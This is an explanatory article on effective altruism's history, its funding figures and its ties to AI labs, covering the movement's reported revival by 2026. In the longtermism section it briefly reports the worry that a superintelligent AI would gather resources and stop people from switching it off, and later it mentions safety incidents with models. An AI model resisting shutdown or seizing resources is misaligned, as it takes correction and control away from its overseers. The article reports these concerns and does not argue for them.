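# Effective altruism's reported return to influence through AI

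## What effective altruism is, how it came to AI, and its fall in 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources, and the movement that grew from it. Its supporters promise part of their income to charity, choose careers for the good they expect to do, and debate which problems deserve the money. In an explainer by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard, Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher who supports the movement, said it has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Artificial intelligence falls under the third.

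No one runs effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises the EA Global conferences and supports local groups, but it has no authority over donors or members. The movement's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out in 2022 to be a fraud, and many people expected the movement to fade. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had regained influence through its ties to AI companies and record funding. Those ties predate the scandal, and the reasoning behind them starts from an essay about famine.

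### Singer's drowning child

In 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of nine million people in East Bengal. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million and the aid given so far at about £65 million. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, wanted to show that people in rich countries who gave nothing were doing wrong, and were not just failing to be generous. His argument goes like this:

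1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to famine relief, and much of what they would give up (new clothes they buy only to look well dressed, for instance) does not compare with a life.
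4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

The argument depends mostly on the principle in step 2, which the pond example is meant to support. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but that is trivial compared with the child's death, so the walker ought to wade in.

Singer then argues that neither distance nor the number of other possible donors separates the pond from Bengal. Distance is irrelevant in itself if everyone's interests count equally. It may once have mattered in practice, because people knew better what their neighbours needed, but relief organisations with staff on the spot had largely removed that excuse. The millions of others who could give don't weaken the duty either, just as a bystander has no less reason to rescue the child when other people are ignoring it. Singer also rejects the argument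 that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough, since that would follow only if everybody actually gave £5.

One worry about the argument is how much it demands. Under the strong version, people should keep giving until another pound would hurt them as much as it would help a refugee. Singer accepted that his principle would change ordinary life beyond recognition. He also considered a practical objection from the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people may ignore a moral code altogether if it demands too much of them. He thought this unlikely, because people's sense of what is possible depends on what those around them do. Giving away half of one's income sounds absurd in a society where a rich man who gives 5% is considered very generous.

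The essay barely discusses where money does the most good, and effective altruism is largely an attempt to answer that question. The answer can conflict with rescuing the child in the pond. In 2006 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked whether a man in an expensive suit should let the child drown so that he could sell the suit and give the proceeds to charity. Appiah thought the man should save the child. In a 2015 debate, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, faced a similar case in which a child and a Picasso were in a burning building. He said that an effective altruist should save the painting and sell it. He later endorsed a milder definition, under which people do the most good they can without breaking other obligations, such as those they may have to people nearby.

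### GiveWell and the pledge

The practical work began among donors who could not find out what charities achieved. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes eight friends in finance who researched charities in their spare time and asked private foundations to share their findings, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time charity evaluator. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP that earlier evaluators had looked mostly at overheads and executive pay. GiveWell tried to find out how much good a charity did, and it came to recommend cheap health programmes in poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria.

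Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had reached Singer's question through a student essay on global poverty and decided to give away most of his lifetime earnings. Giving What We Can (2019) quotes him recalling that people found the plan to recruit others interesting but doubted that anyone would take part. Ord, MacAskill and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, then a doctor in training, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with 23 members, each of whom had promised at least a tenth of their income. Within a year it had 64 members, with pledges worth $21 million.

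Giving a tenth of income is far less than Singer's argument requires, but people with ordinary salaries can do it. The public promise to give that much, now called the 10% Pledge, became the closest thing the movement has to a mark of membership.

Members at first promised the money to organisations that fight poverty in developing countries. In the first half of 2014, the wording changed to helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come", which already left room for preventing future catastrophes. Around the end of the year it changed again and no longer mentioned developing countries. Members now promised their money to whichever organisations could best use it "to improve the lives of others".

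That second change was controversial. The staff argued that a member who came to believe that animal charities did more good should not have to leave. Opponents replied that nearly every morally serious person respects the fight against extreme poverty, that work on animal welfare and preventing human extinction is not as widely respected, and that the organisation would lose credibility by blurring the difference. The staff won, but members must still give where they sincerely believe the money will do the most good. In 2014 the vast majority of donations still went to global health and development, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Giving What We Can later added animals and the long-term future to the areas it works on.

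The movement's name dates from the same years. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that MacAskill co-founded, needed a legal parent organization. They voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### How causes compete

Once donors may give to any cause, they need some way to compare malaria with battery farming. The usual method comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. A fuller version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three parts:

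- *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the problem (good done ÷ share of the problem solved).
- *Tractability*, or solvability, is how far extra effort would get (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources).
- *Neglectedness* is how much difference one more dollar makes to the total effort (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

Multiply the three fractions and the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

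According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. An extra $1 million therefore raises spending on factory farming by at least 1% and spending on global health by about 0.0003%. On neglectedness alone, factory farming is ahead by a factor of 3,000.

The other two numbers in these examples are guesses, used only for illustration. Suppose a donor thinks that ending factory farming would do a tenth as much good as solving global health, and that doubling the effort would solve a tenth as large a share of the problem. Then 3,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 30, so a dollar does thirty times more good for farm animals. A second donor cares much less about chickens and puts the good at a ten-thousandth, with everything else the same. Then 3,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.03, so a dollar does about thirty times more good for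 health. The spending figures are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how much an animal's suffering counts, which the calculation can't settle.

The argument for looking at neglected problems is that the first funders get the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* gives vaccination as an example. Wider coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000, because large funders have since taken up most of the vaccination work. But a problem can also be neglected because experts think it hopeless, and 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a useful measure only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. It also warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. "Malaria" will outscore "global health", which contains it, so people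 can shift the result towards the answer they want by choosing how narrowly to define the problem.

### From bed nets to AI

The ranking favoured AI only after people began to count future lives under scale. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Singer argued that a stranger's life counts the same however far away they are, and longtermists think this should also hold for people who live thousands of years from now.

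Longtermist arithmetic strongly favours reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives (an invented number, and a modest one by longtermist standards). A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives in expectation, meaning the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them. Saving a million lives through malaria programmes, at $3,000 each, would cost $3 billion.

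80,000 Hours built this into its scoring. It takes an openly longtermist view of scale, and in its table it treats a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or to ending extreme poverty. A 0.1% cut ranks with curing cancer. 80,000 Hours also calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and tells readers with other values to use their own. This method is very different from GiveWell's, because researchers can run and repeat trials of whether bed nets reduce child deaths, but cannot run one on whether a research grant lowered the odds of extinction.

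Longtermism gave philosophers a reason to care about extinction above almost everything else, but it didn't identify the likely causes. Many adopted the view of the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The main worry is that a system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. The two movements shared many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities.

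AI also scored well on neglectedness, since very few people in the mid-2010s worked on making advanced systems safe. When 80,000 Hours ranked ten causes in 2016, it put risks from AI first and health in the developing world last, with a gap of more than a thousandfold, according to Effective Altruism Concepts. That figure depended on 80,000 Hours' own assumptions, and readers could take a quiz to see how different ones changed the order. Many in the movement never accepted the longtermist assumptions and kept giving to malaria charities. Even so, large grants went to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

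### Earning to give

A person convinced by all this could work on a problem directly or pay for others to do so. Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* sets three conditions: the job does no harm and pays more than the person would otherwise earn, they donate a large part of the extra income (typically 20% to 50% of their salary), and the money goes to highly effective organisations.

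Its example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. On a salary of $250,000, he could give away $125,000, nearly enough to pay the heads of two non-profits $65,000 each. Kaufman estimated in 2022 that he and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to GiveWell's recommendations. At a cautious estimate of $5,000 per life saved, that half would have saved about 200 people. He left Google that year to work on detecting pandemics, and he and Wise now expect to do most of their good through their work. 80,000 Hours also does not think earning to give is the best path for most people, though press coverage made it the movement's most famous idea.

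The other example was Bankman-Fried. MacAskill put the idea to him when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fortune (2022) says this happened over lunch in 2012, while 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried* says it was after a talk in 2013. He then worked at the trading firm Jane Street and said he gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with others interested in effective altruism, and in 2019 he founded the exchange FTX. By July 2021 estimates of his wealth had reached $16.2 billion. The 80,000 Hours profile, though admiring, noted that such figures were volatile and that he could not sell his stake without driving down the price.

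### People and money in the AI labs

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others, rather than the movement, started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, became involved more than a year later, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work.

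Open Philanthropy cared more about the board seat than about funding OpenAI. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within twenty years, the leading companies would influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on risk, so it wanted to be close to one of those companies. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky among the remaining directors. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

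Anthropic has been connected to the movement since its first year. The Amodeis and five others founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to some of the movement's causes, led its first round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested (Anthropic, 2021). Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, when Anthropic had about 40 staff, and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. These were investments, not gifts, but few other backers at that stage shared the founders' worries so closely.

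Many in the movement also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could do both great good and great harm, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Dario Amodei, who now says he is not part of the movement, signed the pledge in 2010. Infobae, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have signed it, including two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark.

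### The collapse of FTX

In March 2022 the University of Oxford, celebrating Giving What We Can's success, named Bankman-Fried first in a list of notable pledges and put his fortune at around $20 billion. He lost that fortune eight months later, when FTX collapsed. FTX was supposed to hold its customers' deposits, but it had secretly let Alameda use billions of dollars of them for trading, investments and other spending. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on the 11th.

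The movement had quickly come to rely on that money. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation for longtermist causes, opened in February 2022 and had committed roughly $160 million by the autumn. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees had hired people or left jobs because they expected the money. Others had already received theirs and now faced the risk that FTX's creditors would claim it back.

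Effective Ventures was the legal parent of CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In late 2023, its British and American charities agreed in a settlement to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX's philanthropic arm in 2022. The estate also sold FTX's stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to creditors.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Giving What We Can took his name off its public list.

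It is harder to say how far the movement's ideas were to blame. 80,000 Hours had told people not to take harmful jobs in order to donate, and by that rule Bankman-Fried was never earning to give. But it had also held him up as a model, and it later wrote that it felt ashamed of having promoted him. It also concluded that someone who sets out to become a billionaire for charity will be tempted to cheat to keep the fortune, and can tell himself that the cheating serves a good cause, whereas an engineer who gives away half a salary has little to protect. 80,000 Hours now says it is unsure how far to recommend seeking a fortune to give away, and that anyone who tries it should have formal corporate checks and advisers strong-willed enough to object.

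The movement suffered a second setback fifteen days after the verdict. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. The directors gave almost no further explanation, so investors and much of the press supplied their own, which was that effective altruists were trying to wreck the company because they feared AI would cause a catastrophe. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

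## The August 2026 report and the case that the movement has recovered

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that effective altruism was back. According to Gizmodo's summary, *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, the newspaper found more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had taken the 10% Pledge, and well-placed supporters at OpenAI and other fast-growing companies. It also mentioned that Anthropic's founders had promised to give away most of their fortunes. Funding had risen from $1.2 billion in 2024 to a record of about $2 billion in 2025. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told the paper that FTX and a drop in enthusiasm had hurt his organisation, but that it had "more than recovered".

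The Wall Street Journal's own analysis supports the count of Anthropic staff, having found at least 50. But the count is weak evidence of a comeback, because Dario Amodei, who signed in 2010, eleven years before the company existed, counts the same as someone who signed last month. The number is also small next to the 5,300 people whom Anthropic employs, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even if all 60 still worked there, they would be about 1% of the staff. However, the count leaves out employees who give without having signed, and three of the signatories are founders with very large shareholdings.

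The funding figures are better evidence of a change because they compare one year with the next and count money that donors had already given. Much of the other coverage that month was about money still to come. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), for instance, forecast tens of billions of dollars from stock market listings that had not yet happened.

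### What the $2 billion counts

Gizmodo wrongly described the $1.2 billion and the $2 billion as Giving What We Can's own donations. Gizmodo's summary alone doesn't show whether the mistake was its own or the Financial Times's. *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* puts the donations that donors and pledgers record with the organisation at over $80 million a year, about 4% of the larger figure.

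The $1.2 billion comes from a memo that two of its staff wrote about other people's money as well as their own. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, added up the money moved in 2024 by a network of more than 60 organisations that evaluate charities, raise money for them or make grants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was responsible for more than half of it. The next year's memo, Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, covers more than 70 organisations and has the total for 2025 at about $2 billion. The two memos together give this breakdown, in millions of dollars:

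| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 650 | 1,000 | 350 |
| GiveWell | 240 | 490 | 250 |
| All the others | 340 | 490 | 150 |
| Total | 1,230 | 1,980 | 750 |

Although all of these figures are rounded estimates, Coefficient and GiveWell clearly produced most of the increase, about four-fifths. The others grew at a similar rate from a much smaller base. One of them, Founders Pledge, went from $140 million to $180 million. It is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and is unrelated to the promise by Anthropic's founders.

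A donation counts as "money moved" if the donor paid it to one of these organisations and it is meant for a charity that an impact-focused evaluator recommends or funds. Founders Pledge (2026) reports that its members gave almost $298 million to charities in 2025, but Moore leaves out around $120 million of that because it went to charities outside the recommended set. Several grantmakers did not share their figures with him. One is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which he thinks probably moves more than $10 million a year, so the total may slightly understate the money going to AI.

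Deciding which organisations belong to the network also takes judgement. When a reader of the 2025 memo asked why the Gates Foundation was missing, the reply was that Giving What We Can did not know enough about how much of the foundation's grantmaking would qualify. GiveWell is included, although it had about 35,000 donors in 2025 and people can fund bed nets through it without having heard of effective altruism. *Misanthropic Altruism*, an attack on the movement published by Pirate Wires, counts only six grantmakers and gets a smaller total of $1.25 billion for 2025.

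Moore's organisation-by-organisation spreadsheet is not public, so outsiders can check only the parts that the big organisations publish themselves. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), for example, Alexander Berger says the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history.

GiveWell's part takes more work, because there are three different figures for the same year. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), which covers February 2025 to January 2026, it raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before. It directed $427 million to charities, only 8% more. The number that matches Moore's is a third one, the $496 million that donors gave through GiveWell, nearly all of it from people other than Coefficient. (Moore confirmed that he leaves Coefficient's contribution out of GiveWell's line, which avoids counting it twice.)

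The memo's figure for GiveWell is money received, most of which GiveWell had not yet granted. GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money to pay for that year's grants. It began 2025 with $413 million, which covered nearly all of them, and donations during the year were mostly for later grants. By contrast, Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, received about $50 million from one anonymous donor but reported only about $30 million for the year because it was spreading the grants over two years.

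The Financial Times was right that funding had reached a record, since GiveWell also raised more than in any earlier year. But the amount charities received grew by less than the headline totals, which rose by about 60%.

### AI wealth, aid cuts and the rise in giving

AI fortunes are unlikely to have paid for most of the increase, though the article can easily be read as saying they did. Anthropic's shares did not start trading publicly until 19 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), and many employees still cannot sell or give away most of theirs until the spring of 2027. In March 2026, Berger described the AI boom as "poised to drive" new philanthropy. Moore likewise treated the new AI donors as a coming wave and was unsure when or whether their money would arrive.

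Most of Coefficient's extra $350 million probably came from its longtime funder Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Money from other donors more than doubled to over $200 million, which probably accounts for somewhat more than $100 million of the increase. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that Good Ventures' available assets had grown roughly 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. Some of that growth could be AI wealth, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but Coefficient offers no breakdown.

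A few very large gifts explain most of the increase in donations through GiveWell. The number of donors who gave $1 million or more rose from 26 to 39, and their gifts rose from $151 million to $360 million, accounting for $208 million of the $240 million increase. GiveWell's report doesn't name these donors. Some may well work in AI, since Moore notes that some of the people now coming into wealth have given to GiveWell for years.

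Even if AI wealth accounted for the entire increase in GiveWell's million-dollar gifts, in giving from Coefficient's newer donors and in the rest of the network, that would come to about $460 million, or roughly three-fifths of the rise. Only a large contribution from AI through Good Ventures itself would push the share higher. Nobody has evidence for anything close to three-fifths, and the true share could be very small.

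The other obvious explanation is the collapse of American aid. In January 2025 the US government froze much of its foreign assistance, which had been about $75 billion a year, including about $15 billion for global health. GiveWell's researchers forecast that American spending on global health might fall by half. The cuts gave donors who were considering malaria programmes a much stronger reason to give. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of CEA, recommended GiveWell in a New York Times interview as a way to offset the cuts.

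The timing is consistent with donors responding to the cuts, but it is hard to say how much they gave for that reason. When a reader asked Moore, he said he was unsure what role the cuts had played. GiveWell attributes its growth largely to returning donors, who gave 77% more than in 2024, while new donors supplied only $37 million. This rules out a large influx of new donors reacting to the cuts, but returning donors may have given more because of them. GiveWell's spending is easier to trace. It made 25 grants directly in response to the cuts, worth $53 million, or about an eighth of the money it directed that year.

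A Facebook fortune and a few dozen rich donors to global health probably account for most of the rise in 2025. The connection to AI is clearer in where some of the money went. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, accounting for nearly a third of its total increase.

In 2026 funders began to spend in anticipation of AI money that they did not yet have. Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations for the year. In July it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the whole previous decade. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that if much more money will be available for global health in a few years, the best opportunities will then have plenty of funders, and saving a life will cost more than it does today.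 Coefficient therefore thinks it is better to move some spending forward and fund those opportunities now. It also reasons that charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so giving early prepares them to use the larger sums later. Coefficient adds that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, might make the world so much richer that there would be less need for such aid.

Coefficient says that the future funding depends on "extremely volatile assets", which it does not name, and may never appear. It calls the $1 billion a one-off surge. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, draws the obvious conclusion that hopes of AI wealth, and the belief that powerful AI is close, now determine how much is spent on bed nets.

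GiveWell had been preparing for growth anyway. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and that GiveWell had committed over $400 million by mid-2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. GiveWell had also lowered the minimum good that a grant must do per dollar by a quarter, which it expected to allow about $90 million in grants it would otherwise have turned down. It now expects to grant about $1 billion over the year. A report of record funding based on 2026 figures could fairly give AI much of the credit, but the figures in the Financial Times article are for 2025 and do not support that conclusion.

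### Members, pledges and conferences

Robinson's case that the movement has recovered is about people as much as money. In its review of 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) describes the danger after FTX as a downward spiral that could have finished the movement. People who agreed with its ideas stopped saying so in public, and capable people hesitated to apply for jobs with "effective altruism" in the title. Robinson responded by defending the ideas openly and trying to restore growth, which he thought would itself persuade outsiders that the movement was worth joining. He recalls that a journalist wanted to write in early 2025 that effective altruism was not dead, but didn't have the data to support the claim. Robinson says that data now exists.

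The main evidence for a recovery is that the number of people who engaged with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. Engagement had fallen moderately in 2023 and 2024, and CEA reversed the decline while increasing like-for-like spending by only 0.4%. Growth was similar at every level of involvement, from people with a light connection to the movement to its most committed members, which makes it much stronger evidence than growth in newsletter sign-ups alone would be.

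The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* explains that CEA sorts people into tiers by how deeply they have taken part in its activities, then compares the number in each tier with the year before. The measure therefore tracks CEA's reach, which is not quite the same as the size of the movement. CEA ran nine EA Summits in 2025 instead of three, started an online careers course, took over a jobs and opportunities board that would otherwise have closed, and sent more marketing emails. The figure could rise because someone who had supported the movement for ten years went to a new summit in his city, and it leaves out anyone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but never takes part in CEA's activities.

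A reader of CEA's announcement pointed out that 25% growth would be less impressive after several years of decline. If engagement fell by 10% a year for two years, 100 people would become 81, and 25% growth would bring them back to 101. If it fell by 5% a year, the same growth would bring them to about 113. CEA calls the declines moderate but gives no figures, so the result is probably between a full recovery and a modest gain on 2022. Part of the earlier weakness was deliberate. In *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson says that CEA had chosen not to pursue growth during 2024. One of the strategy's aims is to show that "EA is back", which is a reason to look for evidence that CEA did not collect.

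Attendance at EA Global also suggests a recovery. CEA says that in 2025 it held its biggest EA Global ever without lowering the bar for admission. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (November 2026), Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to the turnout at the previous month's New York conference. Neither statement includes a headcount. CEA does report that at the 2025 New York conference 41 people took the 10% Pledge and 37 took a trial pledge (a promise to give a smaller share or for a limited time). Together they made up 8% of attendees, which implies that just under a thousand people attended. Conferences of that size show that a committed core exists and is growing, but CEA selects who may come, and a good turnout is little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

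Giving What We Can had almost 11,500 pledgers in 120 countries by November 2026, according to Infobae. In March 2022, eight months before FTX failed, the University of Oxford reported just over 7,000 in 95 countries. People kept signing after the scandal, but percentage growth slowed from about 40% a year between January 2013, when there were 300 pledgers, and March 2022 to about 11% a year after that. The average annual increase rose from some 730 people to more than 950 over the same periods. Growth was also picking up again in 2025, when Giving What We Can took 24% more new 10% Pledges and 43% more trial pledges than the year before.

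Signing the pledge is a weak predictor of how much a person will give, though. No one enforces it, and Giving What We Can found in the same evaluation that people drop out faster than it had thought. It expects the average new member to donate about $100,000 over a lifetime but credits itself with only $15,000 of that, after adjusting for what people would have given anyway and other factors. Those who stay tend to give more over time, which partly makes up for the losses.

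GiveWell's donor numbers are a useful check because they come from outside CEA and Giving What We Can. Donations through GiveWell more than doubled, from $216 million in 2021 to $496 million in 2025, and the number of donors giving at least $1 million rose from 18 to 39. The total number of identified donors fell from 41,862 in 2021 to 30,777 in 2024, then partly recovered to 35,098 in 2025. On this evidence, the movement raises more money than it did in 2021 but has not regained all of its small donors, at least in global health. Moore estimates that the whole network grew from about 69,000 donors in 2024 to 86,000 in 2025, though these figures count some people more than once and there is no comparable figure for 2021.

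CEA claims the least progress on reputation, saying that its attempts to improve the movement's image outside its own circles have not yet had much effect. It cites research from early 2025 by Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, which found that people who knew of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, about as much as a year earlier, but CEA does not take the main credit for this. It also reports better morale inside the movement, based mostly on anecdotes. One job candidate had avoided anything that would put effective altruism on her CV until she read an April Fools' post mocking people who share the movement's ideas but deny belonging to it. She felt embarrassed and applied to CEA.

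Hoeijmakers told AFP that the movement is now big enough to be "really influencing the world, and that's getting noticed". On this view, the renewed hostility towards it, including from the Trump administration, is a sign of success. The Economist reached the same conclusion in its October leader and linked much of the movement's influence to AI.

### The claim to have been right about AI

People in the movement also argue that it deserves its second chance because they saw AI coming. They began worrying about advanced AI in the mid-2010s, when the best systems could barely hold a conversation and most people thought of the subject as science fiction, and they committed money and careers to it. AI has since improved rapidly, and companies now report some of the failures the movement warned about. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference, told AFP that he had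 found the movement's interest in AI off-putting at first and had been "totally wrong". He thought that without those pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously even now.

The funding record supports much of this. Coefficient began paying for AI safety work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project to train software engineers for careers in AI safety, run by a few people connected with a student initiative at Stanford. The project grew into a programme now called MATS, whose first class had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If Coefficient had waited until the risk was obvious, fewer trained people would have been available to hire.

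Berger gives some of the best testimony because it goes against his own record. He spent most of his career at Coefficient on global health and doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it did not. He admits in his letter that the people who expected human-level AI soon have made far more accurate predictions than he has. He notes that new models have also passed benchmarks much faster than most forecasters and subject experts predicted. He warns in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is also how bubbles form.

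*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a leader from The Economist, calls the movement's repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress "impressive" and says the movement has a point about the risks. It notes that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its latest model on 28 September because the model appeared too dangerous in testing, and that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years ago.

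This case combines several predictions, and the evidence for them is uneven. There is strong evidence for the forecast that AI would advance quickly. There is fairly good evidence for the forecast that capable systems would sometimes behave in ways their makers did not want, although people who write down many frightening scenarios will be right about some of them. The forecast that matters most to the longtermist argument is that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. No incident so far can confirm that, and someone who is right about how fast AI improves can still be badly wrong about the chance of extinction.

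It is also unclear how much credit effective altruism itself deserves. The warnings reached it largely from Yudkowsky and the rationalists, and not everyone near the top of the movement accepted them, as Berger's doubts show. The movement added money, organisation and people willing to change careers. The Economist thinks this help had a downside, because effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope of keeping the technology in careful hands, but probably sped up its development by creating more competing labs. It overstates their part in OpenAI, since Open Philanthropy's grant came only after the lab was founded, but the point about competition applies well to Anthropic.

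The Economist's larger reservation is that nobody can reliably weigh the interests of trillions of possible future people, because the answer depends on guesses about population, technology and how much the future should count. In a crude version of that calculation, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the needs of everyone alive today. The magazine still praises the movement's charitable roots and respect for evidence. It calls effective altruism the century's biggest idea in its headline and "admirable, but dangerous" in the line beneath.

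## The case that AI safety has grown and effective altruism has not

If effective altruists were right about AI, their success may have made their movement unnecessary. People who think the movement is fading often grant that it recognized the importance of AI about ten years before most others did. AI safety has since become a field with its own jobs, funders and training courses, and the people in it no longer need a movement that also asks them to think about malaria and animal welfare. If so, money from AI could enrich the field without reviving effective altruism.

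The argument depends on separating three things that people call "effective altruism": the ideas, the movement and, sometimes, AI safety. MacAskill told Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that the core idea is uncontroversial and that the real disputes are about which causes, charities and careers follow from it. The movement consists of the people who organise around the idea, sign the pledge and go to the conferences. AI safety is a field of work, and someone can spend a career in it without comparing charities.

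### Anthropic's leaders and the label

The best-known people with ties to the movement now say they don't belong to it. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from effective altruism and that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

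In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous burner2 (2025) called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic had no strong ties to the movement. Daniela's husband, the GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic that January. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the pledge, and Askell was the 67th. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company, then included both CEA's head, Robinson, and a former managing director of GiveWell. burner2 thought the Amodeis were free to reject the label, but could simply have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles.

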